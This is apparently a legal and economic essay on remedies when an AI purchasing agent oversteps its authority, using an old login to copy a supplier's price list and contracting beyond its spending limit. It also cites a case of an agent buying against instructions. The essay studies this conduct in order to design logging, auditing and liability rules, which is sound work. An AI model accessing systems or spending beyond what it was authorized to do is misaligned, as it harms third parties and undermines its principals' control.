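Courts and settlements often do not require a company to delete its model. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the AI company Anthropic for copying their books. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, which copyright law permits, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not require it to destroy any models.

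This division was sensible because the judge had faulted the library and not the training. It also shows that an order to destroy files can leave a developer with most of what it wanted. If the wholesaler settled on the same terms, it would pay the supplier, delete the list and keep a model that still encoded the supplier's prices. A large enough payment might make the intrusion unprofitable, but the amount in *Bartz* reflected the number of books and the risk of a trial, not what the books had added to Anthropic's models.

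The December 2022 judgment that ended *hiQ v. LinkedIn* required hiQ to destroy both the LinkedIn profiles it held and the software it had used to collect them. A similar order against the wholesaler would cover the list, the old login and any program the agent had written to copy files from the supplier's system. That would make a second intrusion less likely, which the FTC's wording is not meant to do. The wholesaler would keep the pricing model unless the order expressly covered it as something made from the data.

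Trade secret law offers a more precise alternative. A company that steals a secret can bring a product to market sooner than if it had done the work itself. Judges can cancel this head start by barring the company from using the secret for about as long as honest development would have taken. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which most American states have adopted in some form, allows such an order to continue even after the secret becomes public, if the wrongdoer would otherwise keep a commercial advantage.

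In *Winston Research v. Minnesota Mining* (1965), former employees of a company that made precision tape recorders used its secrets to build a competing machine. The Ninth Circuit upheld a two-year ban, roughly the time a legitimate competitor would have needed to develop a similar machine once the secrets were public. The former employer wanted a permanent ban, but the court thought this would leave the new company worse off than honest competitors. In *Lamb-Weston v. McCain Foods* (1991), the same court upheld an eight-month ban on selling spiral-cut french fries made with a rival's secret blade design.

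Suppose the wholesaler's buyers could have worked out most of the supplier's prices through four months of ordinary bargaining. A judge could bar the wholesaler from using the model to buy from this supplier for four months, but let it use the model for everything else. This remedy would suit a model that is too expensive to retrain and, as in *Nix*, would leave the wrongdoer no worse off than if it had obeyed the law.

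A head-start order works poorly if the wholesaler could never have learned the prices honestly, because the ban would then have to last until the prices were out of date. The order also doesn't address the months before the judgment, when the wholesaler was already using the model, so the judge would need to take the profits from those months separately. The supplier would also need a way to check that the wholesaler had stopped using the model against it, which is harder than checking that a model no longer exists.

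### Europe's rules on unlawfully processed data

Italy has a rule closer to the exclusion remedy than anything in American law. Article 2-decies of its Privacy Code bars the use of personal data processed in breach of data protection law. The rule has no exception for honest mistakes or small amounts of data. It applies to companies as well as public bodies, and to any use, including commercial use.

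The article makes an exception for courts. Under article 160-bis, the ordinary rules of procedure determine whether a judge may rely on documents based on unlawfully processed data. Italy's rule is therefore almost the reverse of the American exclusionary rule, which applies in court but not in business.

The supplier could not rely on article 2-decies to protect an ordinary price list, because European data protection law covers information about identifiable people, not companies' prices. The article would apply if the agent had also copied a customer file showing the names of individual buyers and what each had paid. The wholesaler could not then use that file, even if it made up only 0.1% of the training data and nobody had intended the agent to take it.

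The article does not mention models, however. If the wholesaler deletes the customer file and keeps running a model trained on it, a court would have to decide whether running the model counts as using the data. The answer might depend on whether the model still contains any of the data.

Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the data protection authorities of EU countries, how unlawful training affects the later use of a model. In Opinion 28/2024, the Board distinguished models that still contain personal data from those that are anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining such data through ordinary queries, is insignificant.

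If a model still contains personal data, the unlawful training may make its later use unlawful too, depending on the circumstances. A company that acquires such a model from someone else should check appropriately whether the developer broke the law. If the model is anonymous, the Board thinks the unlawful training should not affect whether running it is lawful. Regulators can still act against the original training by fining the developer, ordering it to erase the unlawful data or, where proportionate, ordering it to erase the model itself.

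The Board's approach would give the wholesaler a way to keep its gain. A pricing model stores patterns in what buyers pay and might never reproduce a buyer's name. If it never does, the wholesaler could probably keep using it, however much it had learned from the customer file, unless a regulator ordered it erased. The wholesaler would have more difficulty keeping a model that had memorized ten buyers' names, even if the file had barely improved it. That is a reasonable result for a law meant to protect the people in the data, but an exclusion remedy would have to depend on how much the file improved the model.

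## Tracing a benefit back to an unauthorized act

Before a court or arbitrator could take anything from the wholesaler, someone would have to prove what the agent was authorized to do, what it did, and what the wholesaler gained because of it. Software can already produce good evidence of an agent's authority and conduct in some settings. Proving the gain is harder, because it requires comparing the wholesaler's position with what it would have been if the agent had stayed within its authorization.

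### What the agent was authorized to do

Payment systems have begun to record an agent's authority in a form that other companies' software can check. Google's system, AP2, uses mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how much it may pay. The signature shows who approved the statement and whether anyone has altered it since.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent drafts a mandate and the user approves it on a screen that runs on ordinary code, not a language model. A user who will be away can set limits in advance by signing an "open" mandate. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase, and the merchant must check the purchase against the limits before completing it. Separate mandates cover the order and the payment, and each produces a receipt.

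If the wholesaler had put its $50,000 limit into a mandate like this, the supplier's software would have rejected the $80,000 order. But the mandate would not have recorded the ban on entering other firms' systems, because AP2 deals only with purchases. A court would need the wholesaler's instructions to its agent as evidence of that ban. The supplier can prove its own refusal more easily, from records of who was entitled to use the old login and until when.

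A mandate may also misstate what the user wanted, because the agent drafts it. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge, but nothing connects the charge to the task. Luitel proposes that the provider keep the original request with the machine-readable limits, and that all three companies record the same reference number for the task.

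AP2 does not specify how long companies must keep mandates or how anyone retrieves them in a dispute. A US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents authorized to act for users to keep real-time records. Luitel points out that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence running from one company's systems to the next.

### What the agent did

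An agent's log can show each step it took. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a log in which each entry records the agent's identifier, the model, the time, the tool it called and a hash of the details it gave the tool. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. Each entry also contains the hash of the one before, so editing an entry or removing one from the middle leaves a hash that no longer matches. The wholesaler's log would show the agent using the old login and opening the price file before it signed the contract. A hash doesn't reveal a file's contents, so someone would also have to keep the file.

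A chain of hashes protects the entries in a log but cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) therefore recommends comparing the agent's log with a record the agent does not write. In a hypothetical example, a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The mail gateway shows that one email went out, but the approval server's complete log contains no approval for it, so the claim is false. The firm has lost the approval server's log for the hour when another email was sent, so Zhao classifies the claim about that email as undecidable.

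The supplier's server log could be the independent record. If it shows a download at 2:14 p.m. and the agent's log shows nothing then, the agent's log is incomplete. A company that holds its own signing key might also rebuild the whole chain after a dispute begins, which is a good reason for an outsider to hold a dated copy of the latest hash, as Zhao suggests.

The supplier must also find out whose agent it was. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that 21 of the 30 agents it examined had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Only seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

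*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the evidence is usually split between the victim, who sees the agent's actions but not the account behind them, and the company hosting the model, which has logs linked to an account but does not see what the agent did outside. Even once the right company is found, it may be unable to tell which customer or employee the agent was serving. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this happens when several people share one set of credentials, or when an agent serves many people and nobody records who set each task. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) warns that even watching everything an anonymous actor does can leave no one to name as a defendant.

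The supplier has a useful clue because the wholesaler signed a contract with it soon after the download. If the agent had copied the list and then bought from a competitor, the supplier might never have connected the copying to the purchase.

### Following the price list through a company

Information-flow tracking attaches a label to data and passes that label on to whatever a program makes from the data. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one file, and Bob, Cara and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a report that draws on both.

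In *Flowsh*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) built a version for the command line, which agents use to run programs and handle files. It stores labels with the files, so the labels outlast the agent's session. The researchers tested it on 17 office tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and compared it with a permissive setup that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that an action was safe. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on the office tasks and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, but its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively.

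Those results concern security and convenience, but the lasting labels would also help a court trace a benefit. If the wholesaler had labeled everything its agent brought back from the supplier's system, the training data for its pricing model would have carried the same label. The labels could not track prices that a buyer had read and remembered.

Labels also tend to spread too far, a problem known as label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in teams of agents working through 20-step tasks. When four steps introduced sensitive data, the share of steps marked sensitive was about five percentage points higher if all messages passed through a central agent than if data went directly to the agents that needed it. More direct connections reduced the spread, but no arrangement reliably prevented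 it.

At the wholesaler, the supplier's label could eventually reach the sales forecasts, the budget and the annual report. The label would prove only that the list might have affected them. A court that excluded everything with the label would apply a rule as broad as the FTC's "in whole or in part".

Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, look for stronger evidence of influence. Their program, NeuroTaint, reads an agent's log after the event and searches later actions for the source's content, including reworded versions. If it finds none, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have acted the same way had the source contained something neutral. They tested it on 400 scenarios, and information flowed from the source to the action in 200 of them. NeuroTaint detected 187 of those flows and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200 scenarios. An earlier system that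 relied mainly on labels detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

In most of NeuroTaint's false alarms, the action only shared a topic with the source or involved information the model could already have known. A court would have to watch for this error, because it would deprive a principal of lawfully obtained knowledge. NeuroTaint also relies on another model's judgment of what the agent would otherwise have done, which is weaker evidence than running the agent again.

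### Estimating what the list added to the model

When the benefit is a trained model, the most direct test is to train it again without the disputed data and compare the two versions. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. For a training item *z* and a question *q*, the usual formula is:

influence of *z* on *q* ≈ ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

L measures the model's error. The two gradients, ∇L, show how small changes to the model's parameters would affect its error on the question and on the training item. H adjusts for how sharply the error curves around the trained model. A large positive score means training on the item probably helped the model produce that answer.

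In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked such scores by training small language models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts. For each fact that only the model trained with those sentences had learned, they looked at the ten highest-scoring training sentences. At most 35% of these mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. The researchers warn that such errors could lead to "unwarranted blame."

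Their retraining also showed that removing one source may make little difference. Among facts that Wikipedia supported well, removing the relevant sentences reduced the model's accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model could apparently infer or guess most of the answers it had previously gotten right from other text. If the wholesaler's own invoices already implied most of the supplier's prices, its pricing model might also lose little accuracy without the list.

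The methods are improving. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when it appeared in 50. Standard scores average over a whole document, so the few words that matter have little effect on the result. The researchers changed how they calculated the scores and counted only the most influential words, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. Repetition would matter in a real dispute too, because a company's records may contain the same price many times.

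The wholesaler's model is cheap enough to test directly, at $10,000 per version, but one comparison may be inconclusive. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that training twice on the same data can produce different models, because training involves chance. A careful expert might therefore want three versions with the list and three without, which would cost $60,000, more than three times the wholesaler's $18,000 profit on the contract. For a large language model, even one comparison may cost too much, and a court might have only an estimate of influence to rely on.

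### Whether unlearning removes the benefit

A principal might offer to remove the data's influence from its model through machine unlearning. Ideally, the resulting model would be statistically indistinguishable from one trained without the data. Many methods aim to approximate this by training the model further to worsen its performance on the unwanted material while preserving it elsewhere.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested five unlearning methods. They trained a language model on the private details of 400 fictitious people, then used the methods to try to remove some of those details. In one case, the model typically answered direct questions about postcodes with nonsense, but an auditor with full access to the model recovered up to 97% of the postcodes that had supposedly been removed. Qian,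 Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six methods on three models and found that light further training could partly restore the removed knowledge.

A model can therefore still contain the data even if it passes a test that only asks it questions. A court should want the model itself inspected, though the wholesaler could avoid the problem by paying $10,000 to retrain it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) add in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that an agent may also keep the information in its memory, search indexes and temporary files. If the wholesaler cleaned only the model, its agent could retrieve the prices from these places the next day.

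Companies can make removal easier by planning for it. LaLonde's *Explaining model disgorgement* describes compartmentalization, in which a developer trains several smaller models on different parts of the data and combines them. If the wholesaler had kept its agent's files in one compartment and recorded where they came from, it would need to retrain only the model for that compartment.

### Running the task again without the price list

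American courts may admit evidence that police also obtained from an independent source or would inevitably have discovered. A judge must rely on testimony and records to decide what police would have found, because detectives cannot repeat an investigation without knowing what they learned the first time. A company can come closer to repeating the work by starting a fresh copy of its agent with the same model and instructions but without the price list, the old login or anything derived from them. Xu and colleagues describe a similar check for unlearning, in which an operator replays a system's history without the unwanted event, keeping everything else the same where possible.

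Suppose a fresh agent finds 3,000 of the supplier's 5,000 prices in public catalogs and the wholesaler's own invoices. The wholesaler now has an independent source for those prices and should be free to use them. The other 2,000 remain off limits. If a catalog appeared only last month, it justifies using its prices from now on, but not keeping profits the wholesaler made from them before it was published.

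The contract is harder to test, because a negotiation needs another side and the real supplier now knows about the intrusion. An independent expert could instead play the supplier, following the pricing rules it used at the time. Suppose that in 20 reruns the fresh agent negotiates prices between $92,000 and $98,000, averaging $95,000. The average would support the earlier estimate that the list was worth $15,000, but individual reruns would put its value anywhere from $12,000 to $18,000, and the court would have to decide who benefits from that uncertainty.

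The agent could not have signed at any of these prices without breaking its $50,000 limit, so the wholesaler would also have to show that a manager would have approved the purchase. If no manager would have, there would have been no honest contract, and the whole $18,000 net profit came from the overreach.

Staff who already know the prices can spoil the test without meaning to. A buyer who has read the list might tell the fresh agent to hold out for $80,000, or point it toward the one catalog with the right figures. The expert should therefore use the instructions the wholesaler logged before the intrusion. The expert should also use a version of the model from before the intrusion, in case its developer has since trained on the session, and start it with an empty memory.

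A company could also keep trying until it got the answer it wanted. If each rerun has a 5% chance of reaching $80,000 honestly, the chance that at least one of 50 reruns will do so is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

The expert should fix the number of reruns in advance and report every result. A rerun in which the agent finds another stray password and breaks in again should not count in the wholesaler's favor.

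Sometimes stolen information reveals which question to investigate as well as the answer. The AI developer whose agent copied a rival's test results could tell a fresh agent to run the same tests, and it would reach the same dead end without seeing the stolen results. But without those results, the developer might not have run the tests for years. A fairer rerun would give the fresh agent all of the developer's research projects and ask which to test first.

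As in the Michigan drunk-driving case, inevitable discovery depends on what would have happened, so the wholesaler should have to show that it would have sent an agent to the catalogs, not just that it could have. Earlier purchases in which it did so might be evidence of this.

### Who should have to prove what

Prosecutors bear the burden of proving inevitable discovery, and principals should bear a similar one. The supplier would first have to prove, mainly from its own server log, that the wholesaler's agent entered its system and could have copied the list. The wholesaler would then have to prove which prices, profits and improvements to its model it would have had anyway. The wholesaler is better placed to prove this because it and its software provider control the agent, the model and most of the records.

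When a record is missing, Zhao would call the matter undecidable, but a court still has to decide who wins. If the supplier lost every such case, principals would do best to keep no logs. *How to Count AIs* (2026) observes that those who use or create AI systems will, other things equal, prefer that the systems' actions be hard to trace to them. A court could reduce the advantage of keeping no logs by presuming, when the wholesaler has none, that its whole $18,000 profit came from the price list.

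The presumption may not be enough, because it applies only after the supplier has proved the intrusion, which is harder without the wholesaler's logs. Suppose the supplier has a 90% chance of proving it with logs and a 40% chance without them. A wholesaler that keeps logs and can show that the list accounts for only $15,000 expects to pay:

0.9 × $15,000 = $13,500

A wholesaler with no logs expects to pay less, even though the court presumes the worst:

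0.4 × $18,000 = $7,200

To remove the advantage, the court would have to presume a gain of $33,750, almost twice the actual profit, which would turn the remedy into a penalty. It would be better to require logs from the start and fine companies that keep none, whether or not their agents overreach.

The law is only beginning to require logs. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic logging, but Zhao notes that this duty takes effect in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. An ordinary purchasing agent probably would not count as high-risk. Until a broader duty exists, suppliers and marketplaces would have to require logs by contract.

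Such a duty can put sensitive data at risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a complete log may contain personal data and the agent's intermediate reasoning, which makes it an attractive target for thieves. A company could encrypt the sensitive parts and let only an independent reviewer open them during a dispute.

Courts should also distinguish a company that never kept logs from one that lost an hour of them in a storage failure, as in Zhao's example. In the second case, a judge could apply the presumption only to what the missing hour might have shown. An individual shopper usually has no control over logging, so the company that runs the agent should bear the burden of producing the records. If that company kept none, the shopper should still be able to use receipts and published prices to show what the toaster would have cost.

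## Would losing the benefit make principals prevent overreach?

Establishing what a principal gained from overreach takes logs, experts and sometimes dozens of reruns. An exclusion remedy might justify that expense simply by taking back what the principal should never have had. The more ambitious case for it is that it would make principals prevent overreach in the first place. That argument has three premises and a conclusion:

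1. Principals tolerate overreach because it pays.
2. The remedy takes away the pay.
3. Principals can prevent overreach at a reasonable cost.
4. Principals will therefore prevent it.

### Testing the premises

Some principals tolerate overreach because they profit from it, like a retailer that reviews only the agent purchases that lose money. The wholesaler forbade the intrusion, so it tolerates overreach only in the sense that it hasn't paid for stronger controls. Losing the benefit also wouldn't deter overreach that earns the principal nothing, such as an agent wrecking a supplier's database.

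The remedy takes away the pay only if someone detects the overreach, and then only the part a court can reach. Dripps (2010), in *The 'New' Exclusionary Rule Debate*, describes the same limit on the exclusionary rule. In a simplified version of his model, police managers favor a search when:

benefit outside court + benefit in court × (1 − chance of exclusion) ≥ cost

Excluding evidence reduces only its benefit in court. An illegally seized gun is off the street even if prosecutors cannot use it. Similarly, the wholesaler's buyers may remember the supplier's prices after they delete the list.

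Preventing overreach can cost more than the price of the software. In the Flowsh tests, stricter control of information lowered completion rates on office tasks by about eight percentage points. If the wholesaler's agent attempts 250 tasks a month and each completed task is worth $50, a similar drop would cost the wholesaler $1,000 a month. It can probably afford that, but it needs a reason to accept the loss.

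### A model of the wholesaler's choice

Let *c* be the monthly cost of prevention and *r* the chance of overreach in a month without it. The overreach yields a gain of *B*, and *d* is the chance that someone detects it and a court strips the gain. Assume that prevention always works and that the wholesaler faces no other liability. With *c* = $1,000, *r* = 0.1, *B* = $20,000 and *d* = 0.6, the expected results are:

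Tolerating overreach: *r*(1 − *d*)*B* = 0.1 × 0.4 × $20,000 = $800

Preventing it: −*c* = −$1,000

Without the remedy, tolerating overreach would be worth $2,000 a month, so the remedy removes most of the reward. But even if overreach were always detected, the reward would only fall to zero, and no company would spend $1,000 on prevention to avoid breaking even. Stripping the gain alone therefore never gives a company a financial reason to prevent overreach, and the conclusion does not follow even if all three premises are true.

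The wholesaler needs to lose something more when a court catches it. If that added loss is *L*, prevention becomes the better choice when:

*L* > (1 − *d*)*B*/*d* + *c*/(*rd*) = $13,333 + $16,667 = $30,000

The $13,333 offsets the chance of keeping the gain, and the $16,667 offsets the cost of prevention. A company that deliberately sends its agents into closed systems could stop at no cost, so an added loss of a little over $13,333 would deter it. Neglect is harder to deter because prevention costs money.

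Some of the added loss would arise without any new penalty. The wholesaler might pay the supplier $3,000 in damages and spend $10,000 retraining its pricing model. If its own legal bill came to more than $17,000, the total would exceed $30,000. Exclusion may therefore deter overreach better in practice than in the model, though mostly because being sued is expensive.

### When the agent could have obtained the gain lawfully

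The result changes if an agent that respected its limits could have made the same $20,000. Suppose the opportunity still arises in one month out of ten. Prevention now secures the gain lawfully:

Preventing overreach: *rB* − *c* = $2,000 − $1,000 = $1,000

Tolerating it: $800

The remedy now works on its own, because overreach puts at risk a gain the wholesaler could have had safely. For this reason, Dripps calls the exclusionary rule "a bounty for legality." In his example, police have good grounds to search an empty house for a murder weapon, and a window is open. They are sure that a judge would give them a warrant and that their department would pay any damages if they went in without one. The threat of losing the weapon as evidence gives them a reason to get the warrant.

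An exception for inevitable discovery undoes this result. If the wholesaler can keep the $20,000 by proving that it would have made the money lawfully, tolerating overreach is worth the full $2,000 whether or not anyone detects it. Prevention is worth only $1,000, so the wholesaler will tolerate overreach. To restore the incentive to prevent it, a court would have to impose a separate penalty of more than $16,667 each time it detected overreach.

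The exception may still be fair, but lawmakers who want it cannot also expect exclusion to deter by itself.

Few lawful alternatives are good enough for the remedy to work alone. With these figures, the lawful gain would have to exceed $18,000. Honest bargaining in the purchasing example would have lowered the price to about $95,000, a gain of only $5,000. Prevention would then lose $500 a month on average, while tolerating overreach would still earn $800.

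### Whether to base liability on gain or harm

In *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, Polinsky and Shavell (1993) raise a more general objection to liability based on the wrongdoer's gain. They imagine someone who would gain $1,000 from a harmful act. If a court will estimate the gain at $950, the person can expect to come out $50 ahead and will commit the act, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. If the person must pay for the harm instead, even a large error in measuring it will probably leave the bill above $1,000.

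Their numerical example has one million people whose gains and harms each range from $1 to $100. Under its negligence rule, people pay only when the harm appears to exceed the gain. Welfare is the total gains minus the total harms from the acts people commit. If courts can misjudge each amount by up to $1, welfare falls 32% below the ideal under gain-based liability but less than 1% under harm-based liability. Even when errors about harm can reach $25, the losses are 35% and 4%, respectively.

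Uncertain harm makes the difference larger. An act that earns $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 in harm has an expected harm of $250. If the person gives up the gain only when harm occurs, the expected payment is $50, which leaves an expected profit of $50.

This is a serious problem for an exclusion remedy, because courts will often underestimate what a stolen file or a better model is worth. But harm-based liability works only if courts count most of the harm. The supplier can prove a loss of only $3,000, but it also sold its goods for $15,000 less than it would have in an honest negotiation, so its full loss is about $18,000. If a court awards only $3,000, it leaves out five-sixths of the harm and the intrusion remains profitable.

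Polinsky and Shavell also find that gain-based liability without fault discourages acts that do more good than harm. For example, an agent might ignore a minor restriction, causing $100 of inconvenience but saving its principal $10,000. Taking away the saving would remove the reason to do something that looks efficient. But the principal can usually ask for access and offer to pay, which lets the owner decide whether it would really lose only $100. Dripps makes a similar argument about illegal police searches, writing that the government has no more right than Bill Gates to break into houses and pay damages afterward.

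Polinsky and Shavell suggest a compromise that suits AI agents better, in which a court takes the gain "plus an additional amount" large enough to deter even if the court has underestimated the gain. They think this could be better than harm-based liability under a negligence rule, because lower payments tend to mean lower legal costs. The compromise also matches the model, in which exclusion becomes effective once the principal stands to lose something beyond the gain.

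### How a larger penalty can discourage monitoring

A larger penalty can discourage companies from monitoring their employees, as *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (Arlen, 1994) argues. American law can hold a company strictly liable for its employees' crimes, however hard the company tried to prevent them. Monitoring may prevent some crimes, but it also produces evidence of the others. In an interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen said that prosecutors often need this evidence to convict the individuals responsible, and that strict liability "will not induce firms to self report and cooperate."

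The same can happen with AI agents. Suppose a court strips the gain and adds a $35,000 penalty. Without monitoring, the wholesaler's expected result is:

0.1 × (0.4 × $20,000 − 0.6 × $35,000) = −$1,300

Now suppose it starts to monitor its agent. This reduces the chance of overreach from 10% to 8%, but the new logs raise the chance of detection from 60% to 90%:

0.08 × (0.1 × $20,000 − 0.9 × $35,000) = −$2,360

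The wholesaler is $1,060 worse off, before paying for the monitoring. A higher penalty would increase this loss, because the wholesaler would now pay it in 7.2% of months instead of 6%. Exclusion without a penalty also discourages monitoring, since the wholesaler would have fewer illicit gains and lose more of them.

Hamdani and Klement reach a related conclusion about penalties severe enough to close a business, such as the conviction that destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. They argue that the threat of such penalties might discourage monitoring within professional firms, contrary to the usual assumption that it makes firms watch their members closely, and that civil fines could deter better in some conditions. An order to delete a company's only valuable model could pose a similar threat.

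A duty to keep logs would not fully replace monitoring, because nobody at the wholesaler would have to read the logs or tell the supplier what is in them.

### Credit for reporting

Lawmakers can respond by treating a company more leniently if it reports its own wrongdoing. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) compares strict liability with schemes that reduce a company's liability if it has a compliance program or reports misconduct to the government. According to Corporate Crime Reporter, two articles by Arlen paved the way for today's deferred and non-prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors postpone or drop charges if a company meets agreed conditions.

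Reporting credit cannot work with exclusion alone because there is no penalty to reduce. If the wholesaler discovers the intrusion and says nothing, it has a 40% chance of keeping $20,000, worth $8,000 on average. If it reports the intrusion, it keeps nothing. With a $35,000 penalty for companies that stay silent, silence costs an average of $13,000:

0.4 × $20,000 − 0.6 × $35,000 = −$13,000

Waiving the whole penalty for companies that report would remove their financial incentive to prevent overreach. The wholesaler could neglect prevention, report whatever went wrong and always break even, which is better than spending $1,000 a month. A company that reports should therefore still pay more than $10,000, so that a 10% chance of paying costs more than prevention. It should also pay less than $13,000, or it will not report.

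A reduced penalty of $12,000 would satisfy both conditions. It would also make monitoring worthwhile if monitoring cost less than $340 a month. If monitoring lets the wholesaler find and report every case of overreach, its expected monthly cost before paying for monitoring is 0.08 × $12,000 = $960, compared with $1,300 for a company that does not monitor.

No legislature will know these figures precisely enough to set the reduced penalty between $10,000 and $13,000. A larger penalty for concealment leaves more room for error. If that penalty were $60,000, staying silent would cost a principal $28,000 on average, so any reduced penalty between $10,000 and $28,000 would encourage both prevention and reporting.

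Dripps proposes a different kind of credit for the police. A judge would first suppress the evidence, then admit it if the police department proved that it had taken adequate steps to prevent a repeat, such as retraining officers. This ties the remedy directly to prevention, but the same rule would be too generous to companies. The wholesaler could wait until its first intrusion was discovered, fix the agent and keep the $20,000. Repairs should reduce the added penalty, but the company should still have to give up the gain.

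### What exclusion did to police behavior

Nobody has tested an exclusion remedy on companies that use AI agents, but researchers have studied its effect on police for decades. *Mapp v. Ohio* created a natural experiment in 1961 by requiring about half the states to start excluding illegally seized evidence. Researchers could compare those states before and after the decision, or with states that already had the rule.

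Oaks (1970), in *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure*, assembled the largest early collection of evidence on the rule. Illinois had adopted it long before *Mapp*, so Chicago's police had had plenty of time to adjust. Yet on 12 sample days in 1969, judges suppressed evidence and dismissed charges against 45% of gambling defendants, 33% of narcotics defendants and 24% of concealed-weapons defendants. Illegal searches were evidently still routine in these cases.

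In Washington, D.C., successful suppression motions affected only 4% of narcotics felony charges and 1% of weapons felony charges. Prosecutors there dropped many weak cases before they reached a judge, and Oaks warned that the difference was weak evidence of which police force behaved better.

In Cincinnati, *Mapp* had no visible effect on arrests or convictions for narcotics and weapons. Average annual gambling convictions fell from 771 to 308, but the police had begun making fewer gambling raids two years before the decision. Oaks suggested that internal discipline and lawsuits against officers helped to control the police in Toronto, where courts did not exclude illegally obtained evidence.

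Oaks reports that Columbia Law School students found a more troubling change in New York City. They compared the reasons police gave for minor narcotics arrests in six-month periods before and after *Mapp*. Uniformed officers reported finding drugs hidden on the suspect in 31% of arrests before the decision and 9% afterward. Reports that the suspect had dropped the drugs or held them in plain view, either of which made the arrest lawful, rose from 28% to 40%. The students suspected that officers were inventing these accounts. Some police and prosecutors told Oaks that officers might instead be rushing at suspects to make them panic and drop the drugs.

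Other evidence suggests the rule changed police behavior. In a 1963 survey by Stuart Nagel, 75% of respondents in states newly bound by the rule thought police were following search law more closely, compared with 57% in states that already had it. These were opinions, and fewer than half of the people he contacted replied. Encyclopedia.com's *Exclusionary Rule* reports that warrant use in major cities in the newly bound states rose from a handful to hundreds a year.

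Oaks concluded that his findings neither proved nor disproved deterrence. He could not count illegal searches directly, and arrests, convictions and seizures can change for many other reasons. He also found no police agency that punished officers when a court excluded their evidence, so an officer might lose a case without any personal consequence.

### Cases lost and crimes added

Later researchers concentrated on how many cases the exclusionary rule causes prosecutors to lose. In a 1982 study, the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, claimed that the rule had a "major impact" on felony arrests in California. Davies (1983), in *A Hard Look at What We Know*, reviewed the study's data and seven other studies and found the claim exaggerated. Prosecutors rejected 0.8% of felony arrests and 2.4% of drug arrests because of illegal searches, while the 1982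 study had suggested 30% for drug arrests. Counting every stage from arrest to trial, he estimated that California lost at most about 2.35% of felony arrests because of the rule.

These numbers show that exclusion led to few lost cases, but not that it deterred illegal searches. A low rate of lost cases could mean that police were obeying the law, or that most illegal searches never came before a judge. Dripps describes a study by Jon Gould and Stephen Mastrofski that supports the second explanation. Observers accompanied police in a medium-sized city and recorded 115 searches. The researchers judged 34 unconstitutional, and in 31 of those the police neither arrested nor cited the person searched, so the exclusionary rule could not have affected those cases.

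Raymond Atkins and Paul Rubin (2003) used FBI statistics to compare crime in states that *Mapp* forced to adopt the rule with crime in states that already had it. According to Dripps, they estimated that *Mapp* increased assault by 18%, robbery by 7.7%, burglary by 6.3%, auto theft by 4.4% and larceny by 3.9%.

Dripps doubts that the rule caused all of this. Crime had fallen in states that adopted exclusion voluntarily, and Atkins and Rubin suggested that those states might have differed from the rest. Dripps replies that the states bound by *Mapp* might have differed too. If they moved police from ordinary crime to drug enforcement soon after 1961, that could have raised reported thefts and assaults.

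He also points out that any effective limit on the police will let some crimes happen. If illegal searches had been preventing robberies, stopping those searches by any means would have increased robberies. So Atkins and Rubin's results, if correct, are evidence that exclusion changed police behavior.

Rubin has proposed replacing exclusion with damages paid by police departments. In Dorf on Law's *Exclusion or Damages* (2009), David Gold questions whether this would reduce crime, since departments that paid damages would have less money for catching criminals. Gold supports adding damages to exclusion, and he considers which is more efficient to be an empirical question that Rubin did not address.

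### What the police studies suggest about companies

The studies give only modest support to the idea that losing the benefit would make companies prevent overreach. They suggest that an organization may train its staff and follow procedures when a court would otherwise take away something it wants. They also show that it may carry on as before when it doesn't want a conviction, or when nobody is likely to find out. An exclusion remedy would probably influence a company that needs to sell a product built on disputed data more than one that only wants to know a competitor's prices.

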